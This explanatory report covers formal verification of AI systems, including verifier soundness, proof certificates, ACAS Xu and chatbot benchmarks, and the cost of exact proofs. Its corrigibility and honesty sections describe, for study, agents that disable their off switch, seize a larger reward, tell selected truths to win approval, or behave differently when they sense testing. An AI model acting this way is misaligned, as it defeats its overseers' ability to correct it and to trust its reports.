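# Alignment proofs: what formal guarantees about AI systems can verify, and how their cost grows with network size

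## What an alignment proof is and what it is a proof about

An alignment proof is a mathematical proof that an AI system, as modelled, meets a written specification meant to capture safe or intended behaviour. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove facts about programs instead of testing them. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces formal verification to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always finishes and gives the right answer. Proofs about neural networks, the learned programs behind most current AI, are much more recent.

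"Alignment proof" does not name a single established method, and "alignment" is used loosely. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that most current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have. Most existing proofs are also about behaviour.

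### A claim about every input

Such a proof concerns a system f, which turns an input x into an output f(x). It covers a domain D, the set of inputs over which the result holds. The specification φ is an exact statement that is either true or false of an input and its output taken together. What the proof establishes is then:

for every x in D, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) defines the alignment verification problem in this form. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a close variant for neural networks, which requires that every input in one set produce an output in another.

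A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a domain, including inputs that nobody will ever try. Running a sorting program on a thousand lists and getting each back in order shows only that it works on those lists. It could still fail on a list with a length or a pattern of repeated values that none of the thousand had. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out one exception, which is that when the set of inputs is finite, one can test them all, and the test is then a proof.

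An attempted proof exposed a bug in TimSort, the default sorting method in Java, Python and Android. De Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, estimate that billions of devices and services use it. TimSort divides its input into sorted stretches and records their lengths in a small block of memory. That block is large enough only if each recorded length exceeds the sum of the next two. The program checked this condition on the last three lengths, and its designers assumed that it then held for all of them. A team that included de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove this assumption and failed because it was false. The team built an input that crashed the program. Checking the last four lengths fixed the bug.

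According to the abstract of *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), the team then proved that the repaired version is free of this particular bug, which is a much weaker result than proving that it sorts correctly.

Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, proved the fuller claim for a different and faster sorting program. Their φ requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second condition, a program that overwrote every entry with zero would pass. Their D is every array of whole numbers with up to 2³¹ − 256 entries, roughly two billion. They also had to prove that the program always finishes, and in doing so they found that the original version ran forever on an array that held one value many times. The proof covers about 900 lines of code and took a million steps, 4,000 of them by hand,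 and four person-months of work. It assumes that the computer never runs out of memory. For a few small routines whose only input was a single 32-bit number, the team tried every number.

### A neural network small enough to prove by hand

A neural network is a function f built from layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a constant called a weight, adds the results and one further constant, and applies a simple function to the total, z. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so a negative total becomes 0 and any other total is unchanged. Training sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments based on a large body of examples. Verification usually starts after training, when f is fixed.

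*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example network with two inputs and three ReLU units. The first unit computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂). It feeds the other two, which compute p = max(0, −2a) and q = max(0, a). The output is y = p + 2q. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, then a is 1, p is 0, q is 1, and y is 2.

Now let both inputs take any value from 1 to 2, and suppose the specification is that the output always stays above −1. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs. But a ReLU unit never produces a negative number, so p and q are at least 0, and so is the output, p + 2q.

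That argument doesn't use the domain, but proving a different specification, that the output never exceeds 2, requires it. Since a is never negative, p is always 0 and the output is 2a. In the domain, both inputs are between 1 and 2, so x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 and the output is at most 2. At the inputs 5 and 1, which are outside the domain, the output is 8. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which covers only inputs in the domain.

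In these arguments, f is a function over exact real numbers, but computers round. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a number about three millionths larger. A property proved for the mathematical network can therefore be false for the running program.

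### Sound, complete, and open to checking

For networks with more than a few units, people use a program called a verifier, which takes f, D and φ and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two properties researchers use to classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if the claim holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the claim holds.

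Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that searches for a violation and returns "true" when it finds none counts as complete, because the search cannot find a violation if none exists, but such a program is only a test. For safety, soundness is the property to insist on, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system, while a sound but incomplete one fails to certify some good systems.

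Completeness does not guarantee speed either. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, but that can still be longer than any project lasts. For programs in general, no verifier can guarantee an answer even in finite time, a limit that logicians call undecidability. Usage also varies between papers, and even within one. Agarwal's introduction applies "soundness" to a procedure that makes neither kind of mistake, while the formal definitions later in the same paper treat the two kinds separately.

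Verifiers are large programs with their own bugs and rounding errors, so a result of "true" may be wrong. One way to address this is to have the verifier produce a certificate, a finite record that lets someone else check the proof without having to find it again. This is easy when the claim is false, because the certificate is a single bad input that anyone can check by running the network on it. Certifying that no bad input exists takes more work.

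In the example above, the equation y = p + 2q proves that the output cannot be −1 or less, because p + 2q is at least 0. The certificate only needs to give this equation a multiplier of 1 and the others a multiplier of 0. In general, a certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each equation in the network. The Farkas lemma guarantees that a suitable list exists whenever a set of linear equations and bounds contradict one another. ReLU units are not linear, so where a unit's bend prevents such a proof, the verifier considers two cases separately, one where the unit outputs zero and one where it passes its total through. The verifier may then split again on another unit. The certificate becomes a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch.

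Checking one list takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients in the equations and the length of the numbers. Most of the computation comes from the tree. Isac and colleagues measured verification and checking times on ACAS Xu, a family of networks with 300 ReLU units each that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Verification took 266 seconds on average and checking the certificates took 66, though the first average includes queries that ended in a counterexample and the second does not. The average certificate held about 302,000 lists of multipliers. When the verifier discarded steps the proof did not need, verification rose to 295 seconds and checking fell to 8.

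Finding a proof usually takes longer than checking it, provided the certificate is kept short. On a larger image-classifying network, with 1,750 units, checking the untrimmed certificates took 1,633 seconds and finding them took 1,278. With trimming, checking took 266 seconds and finding took 1,583.

Certificates also shrink the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proof to apply but has not been proved. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that with certificates, one need trust only the checker, a much simpler program than the verifier. The checker can still be wrong, since the one built into Marabou, the verifier that Isac and colleagues used, uses rounded arithmetic. To address this, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a second checker in Imandra,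 a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proved it correct, along with the Farkas lemma.

### Two meanings of "nodes"

How the effort of proving a guarantee grows with network size depends on the kind of network. Albarghouthi uses "node" for a single neuron in a neural network, as do Isac and colleagues, while distributed-systems engineers use it for a computer connected to others. To keep the meanings apart, this report uses "unit" for the neuron, "machine" for the computer and "agent" for an AI system that acts among others.

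A proof takes more work as ReLU units, machines or agents are added, but for different reasons. Each extra ReLU unit lets the network's function f bend in one more place, which in the worst case doubles the number of cases an exact proof must cover. An extra machine doesn't change f. If a hundred machines must each verify a result, the theorem is no harder to prove, but each machine must receive a certificate and check it. Adding an agent changes the system under study, because each agent's actions become part of what the others face. Two agents with ten possible actions each have 100 joint actions at every step, and three have 1,000. A method that limits one kind of growth may not help with the others.

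### The right system, or the system built right

A proof establishes whether f meets φ, but not whether φ was the right specification. Engineers call the first question verification and the second validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes them as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?". The zero-writing sorter, for example, could be proved to meet a specification that required only an ordered output, even though it does not sort its input.

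Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe what a proof can establish about an agent, a system whose actions change the environment that supplies its next inputs. A theorem about an agent takes the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies these requirements", so it needs a mathematical description of the environment, called a world model. An agent with such a proof can still fail in two ways. The assumptions may be false of the real world, or the agent may meet the requirements and still do something nobody wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible may keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, because the requirement is about the amount of dirt collected instead of the cleanliness of the floor.

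Russell and colleagues think the specification itself cannot be proved right, at least not in any straightforward way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to prove it against. The same difficulty arises with concepts much simpler than human values. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, which is why people train networks for the task. Verifiers therefore work on narrower properties that can be written down, such as that a small change to a photograph leaves the network's answer unchanged.

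Agarwal goes further and argues in the paper's introduction that alignment's lack of a formal target is structural, so that every specification is a proxy, a formal objective that stands in for what people value. Agarwal does not prove this claim, and for the theorems assumes for the sake of argument that a formal target exists.

### Behaviour, correct running, and goals

"Proving an AI safe" may mean proving any of three claims. One is about the model's behaviour and has the form "for every x in D". For example, a collision-avoidance network of the kind Albarghouthi describes should turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left, and one can try to prove that it does so for every such approach x in a stated range D.

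A proof of computation is a cryptographic proof that a stated model produced a stated output. It can show that the advice a pilot received this morning came from that network, and not from another program or a computer that had made an error. It does not show that the advice was good, since a network that steers aircraft into each other also yields valid proofs of computation. The behavioural proof applies only to the network it was made for, so it does not help a pilot whose airline has installed a different one.

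The last claim is that the system has good goals. This hardly makes sense for the collision-avoidance network, but people do want it established for general-purpose AI agents, and neither of the other proofs does this. Agarwal stresses that two systems can give identical outputs on every test while one pursues the intended objective and the other pursues something that happened to coincide with it in training. A behavioural proof is less exposed to this problem than a test, because a proof that no input in D leads to a forbidden output holds whatever the system's goals are. The goals still matter for inputs outside D and for behaviour that φ does not cover.

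## Which properties of an AI system have been stated and proved

### One picture and its neighbours

A network is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input alters its label. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper about a verifier for ReLU networks, define this for an input x₀ and a radius δ:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, f gives x and x₀ the same label.

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, so every pixel in a picture may change by up to δ at once. Even small pictures can be changed in too many ways to test them all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes a benchmark with pictures made of 3,072 numbers and a δ of 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If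 each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² pictures to test, a number with 1,466 digits.

Local robustness compares a network's answers with each other, not with the correct answer, so a network that labelled every picture "cat" would be robust everywhere, at any radius. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures whose label is both correct and provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network in the competition report labels 83.54% of the test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at δ = 2/255. For a network of the same design at δ = 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

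A proof for one picture does not cover other pictures. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must receive scores within ε of each other. The definition uses scores because a classifier with two labels has a border between them, and a tiny change close to the border flips the label. To prove the global version, the verifier must handle two copies of the network at once over the whole input space, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

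A "small" change here must also be small in every pixel. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than 1/255, though a person would hardly notice. Some benchmarks use other kinds of change. One covers the pictures a camera would take if it moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another attaches a second network that slants handwritten digits, and the proof covers exactly the slanted digits that network can produce within a set range.

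### Advice to an aircraft

For the ACAS Xu networks, which help drones avoid collisions, the domain is a range of flight situations that isn't centred on a single example. Engineers first built the system as a table of over two gigabytes that turned sensor readings into advisories. An experimental version replaces the table with 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possibilities).

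A network takes five numbers as input: the distance ρ from the drone to the other aircraft, called the intruder; the angle θ to the intruder, measured from the drone's heading; the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's; and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

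Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

for every input with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960 feet per second, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The limits on θ keep the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and a ψ of π, about 3.1416, means it is flying in exactly the opposite direction. To prove the property, the verifier searched this region for an input at which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, and found none in any of the 42 networks to which the property applies. The other three networks are for cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute.

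This result is weaker than it may seem, because any turn satisfies the property, including a turn the wrong way. The region also covers only one side of exactly head-on. Angles in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side but excludes the matching headings on the other, just above −π. Aircraft in this region approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by three degrees per second, which moves the drone less than 30 feet sideways in that time, so no advisory can keep the two aircraft 500 feet apart if they are at the same altitude.

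The other properties had mixed results. Property 1 requires "clear of conflict" to score below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. It held for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four. Property 8 failed, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had already shown. The researchers planned to retrain that network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

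The proofs also rest on rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Each of the ten properties covers a single run of a network, but a flight consists of many runs, with the aircraft moving in between, so none of the properties states that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the requirement that no sequence of one-second steps may lead from a starting distance of more than 60,760 feet to a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided the possible collisions into small groups and worked backwards from each to check whether a flight could have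 led there.

To make this feasible, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. When the rounded system failed, they made the grid finer, until they found flights in which the original networks also caused a collision. A network can therefore satisfy property 3 and still steer a drone into another aircraft. When they narrowed the drone's range of speeds, they could prove the rounded system safe.

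### Safety over a whole range of states

Control engineers have a way of proving safety over many steps without following every flight. They look for a function V of the system's state, which they call a safety certificate, although it is not a record of a proof. V marks a state s as approved when V(s) ≤ 0. Let h(s) ≤ 0 mean that s breaks no safety rule, and let F(s) be the state one step later, with the controller in charge. In the usual form, the specification has two parts:

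for every s in the domain, if V(s) ≤ 0 then h(s) ≤ 0;

for every s in the domain, if V(s) ≤ 0 then V(F(s)) ≤ 0.

Suppose every approved state is safe, and an approved state always leads to another approved state, a property called forward invariance. Then a system that starts in an approved state stays safe indefinitely, so a proof about one step covers any number of steps.

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, approaching it at v metres per second, and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. The safety rule requires only that d stay at or above zero. A car 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second still satisfies that rule, but it needs 40 metres to stop. A suitable certificate is V = v²/10 − d, the stopping distance minus the distance left. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, V is −10. After one second of full braking, the car is 32.5 metres away at 15 metres per second,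 and V is still −10.

The cersyve benchmark, in the report by Ladner and colleagues, contains nine control tasks of this kind, with states of two to six numbers. It combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network, so that an ordinary verifier can check both conditions. The claim covers the whole bounded state space, which makes it much larger than a claim of robustness around one picture, though the system has very few inputs.

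A certificate can satisfy both conditions and still be useless. If V is positive everywhere, it certifies no states, and both conditions hold because they never apply. A proof is therefore only as useful as the set of states that V certifies. If that set reaches the edge of the domain, the next step may take the system outside the domain, where nobody has checked V.

F is also a model of the world. In a related benchmark on the stability of a small drone, F is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof applies to a drone that moves exactly as the network predicts.

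### Questions to a chatbot

The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to language in two tasks. In the first, a small network has to recognise that a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, however the user phrases the question. This task comes from rules, such as recent EU legislation, that require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when asked. The second task concerns harmful advice from medical chatbots.

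Verifiers work on numbers, so the benchmark's makers, Casadio, Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Dinkar, convert each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, called an embedding, with the help of a language model called Sentence-BERT. For each positive sentence in the data, they generate variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having another language model, Vicuna, rephrase the whole sentence. They embed the variants and draw the smallest box B that contains all the resulting points. The network f that classifies the points has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, one for each class. The specification is:

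for every z in B, f gives z the positive label.

The competition used 1,080 such claims. A proof of one covers infinitely many points, including all the variants in the sample, but it may not cover every sentence with the same meaning, because the box depends on which variants the makers generated. In two dimensions, if three variants have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.4, 1), the box runs from 0 to 1 in both directions. A fourth phrasing of the question, at (1.3, 0.5), lies outside the box, so the network may reject it without contradicting the proof.

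The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and possibly some that represent sentences with a different meaning. In 30 dimensions it has 2³⁰ corners, over a billion, and the sampled variants may be nowhere near most of them. Proving the claim over the whole box can therefore require the network to give the positive label to a sentence that should not have it. A larger box would include more paraphrases but make this problem worse.

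The proof covers neither language model. The theorem about f remains true even if Sentence-BERT places an ordinary question far from its paraphrases, or Vicuna changes the meaning of a sentence while rephrasing it. The theorem also covers only recognising the question, and another program determines whether the chatbot then answers truthfully. The researchers suggest using networks like f as filters in front of larger systems, where the proof would apply only to the filter.

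The 2026 competition also includes two transformers, the type of network on which most language models are based. Both classify images, and the specification is again local robustness. One has two layers and the other has three. Each has about 70,000 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. The benchmark uses a simplified transformer design to make verification easier.

### An agent that accepts correction

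An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) takes his definition from a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky. Under that definition, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from asking, does not try to bring about its own shutdown, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its task.

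Nayebi first studies a game with a single round. An assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant may send messages, and then it chooses between acting at once, which disables the off switch; proposing an action and waiting for approval; and shutting itself down. If it waits, the human either approves or switches it off. Five objectives, in order of priority, score the outcome:

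| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting down |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the expected chance that the off switch works is unchanged, down to −1 otherwise |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if a chosen set of other measures, such as the state of the power supply, is unchanged on average, down to −1 otherwise |
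| U₅, the task | usefulness of the outcome, between −B and B |

The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights are positive and decrease from α₁ to α₅. Three further conditions keep them far enough apart:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest penalty that U₄ can impose. The theorem is that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits whenever it can, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, keeps its impact to a minimum and, within those limits, does the task as well as possible.

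With B = 1 and c = 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all three conditions. The best result of acting without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The worst result of waiting, with a lie, a high impact and a useless outcome, is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, so waiting scores higher whatever else happens. The proofs for truthfulness and low impact use the same kind of comparison further down the list.

The theorem applies to an idealised agent that has exactly these objectives and maximises them perfectly, not to any trained model. Deference is also almost an assumption, since U₁ directly rewards waiting, and the resulting assistant asks permission for everything it does. The mathematics shows how large the weights must be for nothing else to outweigh the reward for waiting.

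Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. The weighted total above is itself a single number, but the two results are compatible because the environments in the impossibility proof contain an action that the five-objective game lacks. That action permanently replaces the agent's reward with a larger constant, so a reward-maximising agent will always take it.

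Being corrigible does not make an agent useful. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The corrigible assistant waits for approval, gets it and takes the more harmful action. To prove that the human's average outcome is at least zero, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is harmless on average.

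Two extensions bring the result somewhat closer to real systems. The first allows the agent to learn the objectives imperfectly. The chance that it acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most a constant times the error. With the weights above and perfect planning, keeping this chance below 1% requires an error of about 0.001 on a total that runs from −20 to 12. The paper's abstract calls this a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. Keeping the largest error small is much harder, because training can make the average error small and still leave large errors in rare situations.

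The second extension covers many rounds, and agents that create copies of themselves, provided that each copy inherits the same objectives. A reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now. Nayebi writes that when c = 1, suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3, and that for larger values one must cap the rewards. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values of γ such as 0.99. The theorem's conditions seem to require γ to be even smaller than 1/3. One of them requires α₄ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where α₅ is multiplied by B in the sum. The first three weights are each larger than α₄, so this sum is more than 4α₄, and γ must be below 1/9.

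A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, the post in which Nayebi summarises this work, objected that an agent with strictly ranked objectives and an uncertain view of the future will in practice attend only to the first objective, because some small difference in it will nearly always decide the matter. Nayebi replied that U₁ to U₄ are tests of a single step, and that the best action at that step does not depend on predictions about later ones. The reader accepted this for the formal model but said the challenge was to build an actual AI that is so short-sighted about those four objectives. The proof for many rounds assumes the worst about all later rewards instead of relying on this short-sightedness, and that assumption leads to the limit on γ.

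Nayebi calls his framework the first implementable one, though earlier work also had proofs. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for agents of any ability and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which contain no forces strong enough to break it. For today's language models, Nayebi suggests measurable substitutes for his objectives, such as, for U₁, the probability that the model produces its stop signal and, for U₃, its accuracy on factual questions. The guarantee would apply to these models only to the extent that the substitutes match the objectives in the theorem.

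### What "honest" and "harmless" would need

U₃ is the closest thing to honesty in any of these specifications, and it is easy to define only because the game is so simple. The assistant speaks a formal language with a finite vocabulary, and each message is true in a definite set of situations. A message passes if the actual situation is in that set. Nayebi cautions in the post that this is truth within the game and not "universal truth". For a chatbot that speaks English, φ would need a rule that assigns such a set to every sentence, including vague, figurative and disputed ones, and a description of the world to check the sentences against.

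Even then, φ would capture truth and not honesty. Suppose an assistant believes that a bridge is closed and tells a driver that it is open, and the bridge happens to have reopened that morning. The message passes U₃, but the assistant was dishonest. If it had sincerely repeated an outdated report, it would have been honest and failed. A specification of honesty would look more like this:

for every x in D, if f(x) asserts p, then the system believes p.

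Someone would have to define "believes" as a quantity that a verifier can compute from the network's weights and activations. That definition would become part of the trusted base.

Another difficulty is that an assistant that sends no messages gets the maximum score on U₃ and satisfies the formula above. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information, and he relies on U₄ to limit the damage. But among the true messages with the least impact, the optimal assistant still chooses the one that leads the human to give the reply that scores best on the task. If the task score is slightly wrong, this amounts to telling people selected truths to win their approval. Ruling this out would require another condition about what the listener needs to know.

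Some parts of honesty involve comparing answers. For example, a system should answer a question the same way whether or not it has signs that someone is testing it. A specification of this property must relate two runs of the same network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard language for the competition's specifications could not express such specifications until a new version came out in 2026.

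The input and output alone are often not enough to determine whether an answer is harmless. The same advice about a dose of medicine can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another, so φ(x, f(x)) has no definite value without a model of who will read the advice and what they will do with it. The specification must also list which outcomes count as harm and how likely each is allowed to be. None of Nayebi's five objectives refers to injury to people, although a measure of it could be added to U₄. A simpler option is to define harm by labelled examples, much as safeNLP does with its medical sentences. A proof would then rely on the labels' definition of harm, including any mistakes in the labels.

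## Why exact proofs become costly as a neural network grows

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its total z through, or off and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants. Finding its largest output is then a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. An exact proof can go through every combination of states and solve one linear program for each, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

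This number is an upper limit. A unit whose total stays positive for every input in the domain is always on, so it needs only one case. Only undecided units, whose totals can be positive or negative within the domain, add cases. Some combinations of states are also impossible. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches state along a straight line in the input plane. Fifty lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so a single layer of 50 units has at most 1,276 cases to check, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. More inputs and more layers allow many more cases.

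### Bounds for a network with two units

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1, and the network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Interval bound propagation is the way to bound y that takes the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each value forward through the network. Both totals, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output is between 0 and 2, and y is between 0 and 4.

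These bounds are correct, but no input produces an output of 4. The first unit outputs 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Interval bounds lose this connection because they keep only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) show in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the loss occurs even without ReLU. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds put it between −4 and 4.

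A linear relaxation preserves the connection. It replaces the bent function max(0, z) with a straight line that never falls below it. For a total between −2 and 2, that line is (z + 2)/2, which equals the ReLU's output at both ends of the range. This gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the bound falls from 4 to 3. The bound is still too high because the line lies above the ReLU in the middle of the range. At z = 0, for example, the ReLU outputs 0 and the line gives 1.

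The four exact cases give the true maximum:

| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The relaxation therefore proves the specification "y never exceeds 3" without case splitting. It cannot prove "y never exceeds 2.5", although that is also true, so a verifier that used only this relaxation would return "unknown". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proves soundness from two facts. The relaxed network allows every value that the real one can produce, and enlarging a set of values cannot lower its maximum.

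### What the bounds cost

CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, applies this idea to networks with many layers. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with a straight line, above or below the ReLU depending on the sign of the unit's weight. It then writes each total in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. The result is one linear function of the inputs, and the signs of its coefficients identify the corner of an input box where it reaches its maximum.

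For lower bounds, any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, but the slope affects how tight the bound is. In the two-unit network, a slope of 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, where 2x₁ can be as low as −2, while a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. The α-CROWN refinement adjusts each unit's slope separately, by repeated small steps like those used in training.

Interval bounds use each weight twice, so they take about twice as many multiplications as running the network once. There are w² weights between two fully connected layers of w units, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula includes all of them, although they give the complexity as O(n) per layer. CROWN takes more multiplications because the line for each unit depends on the range of that unit's total. If CROWN also computes those ranges, it needs a backward pass from every layer, and each step of that pass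 multiplies two w × w matrices. For L layers, this comes to roughly L²w³/2 multiplications. Doubling the width of every layer therefore multiplies the work by four for interval bounds and by eight for CROWN, while the number of exact cases is squared, from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ.

The bounds that take little compute get looser with depth, and can do so quickly, because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split CROWN's work between two graphics processors to save memory, which forced them to use interval bounds for some of the ranges inside the network. A digit classifier with two layers of 256 units needed no such substitution, and its bounds matched ordinary CROWN's almost exactly. With four layers, the lower bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by up to 5.64, and with six layers by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but a lower bound hundreds of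 units too low proves very little.

### Splitting only where the bounds fail

Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting. The verifier first computes a relaxed bound. If that bound does not settle the claim, the verifier picks an undecided unit and computes a new bound for each of two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

For the claim that y never exceeds 2.5, the first bound is 3, so the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, and this case is settled. If it is on, the relaxation of the second unit gives

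y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3,

which is still too high. The verifier then splits on the second unit, and in both of the new cases y is at most 2. The proof took three cases instead of four, because the second unit did not need splitting when the first was off. The saving can be far larger in a bigger network. If there are 300 undecided units and the bounds settle a case after 20 splits, that one case covers 2²⁸⁰ combinations of states.

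A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square of inputs at x₁ = 0.5 narrows the ranges of the totals on each side, so the lines fit more closely. The bound is about 2.14 on one side and 2.4 on the other, so two cases are enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this strategy suits control tasks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. It works poorly for photographs, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Splitting inputs may also never finish. The true maximum of y is 2, but no finite number of cuts proves "y never exceeds 2" with this relaxation, because some box always contains the corner where both inputs are 1, and the second unit is undecided in that box however small it is. Splitting on units always finishes, because once every unit has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact answer.

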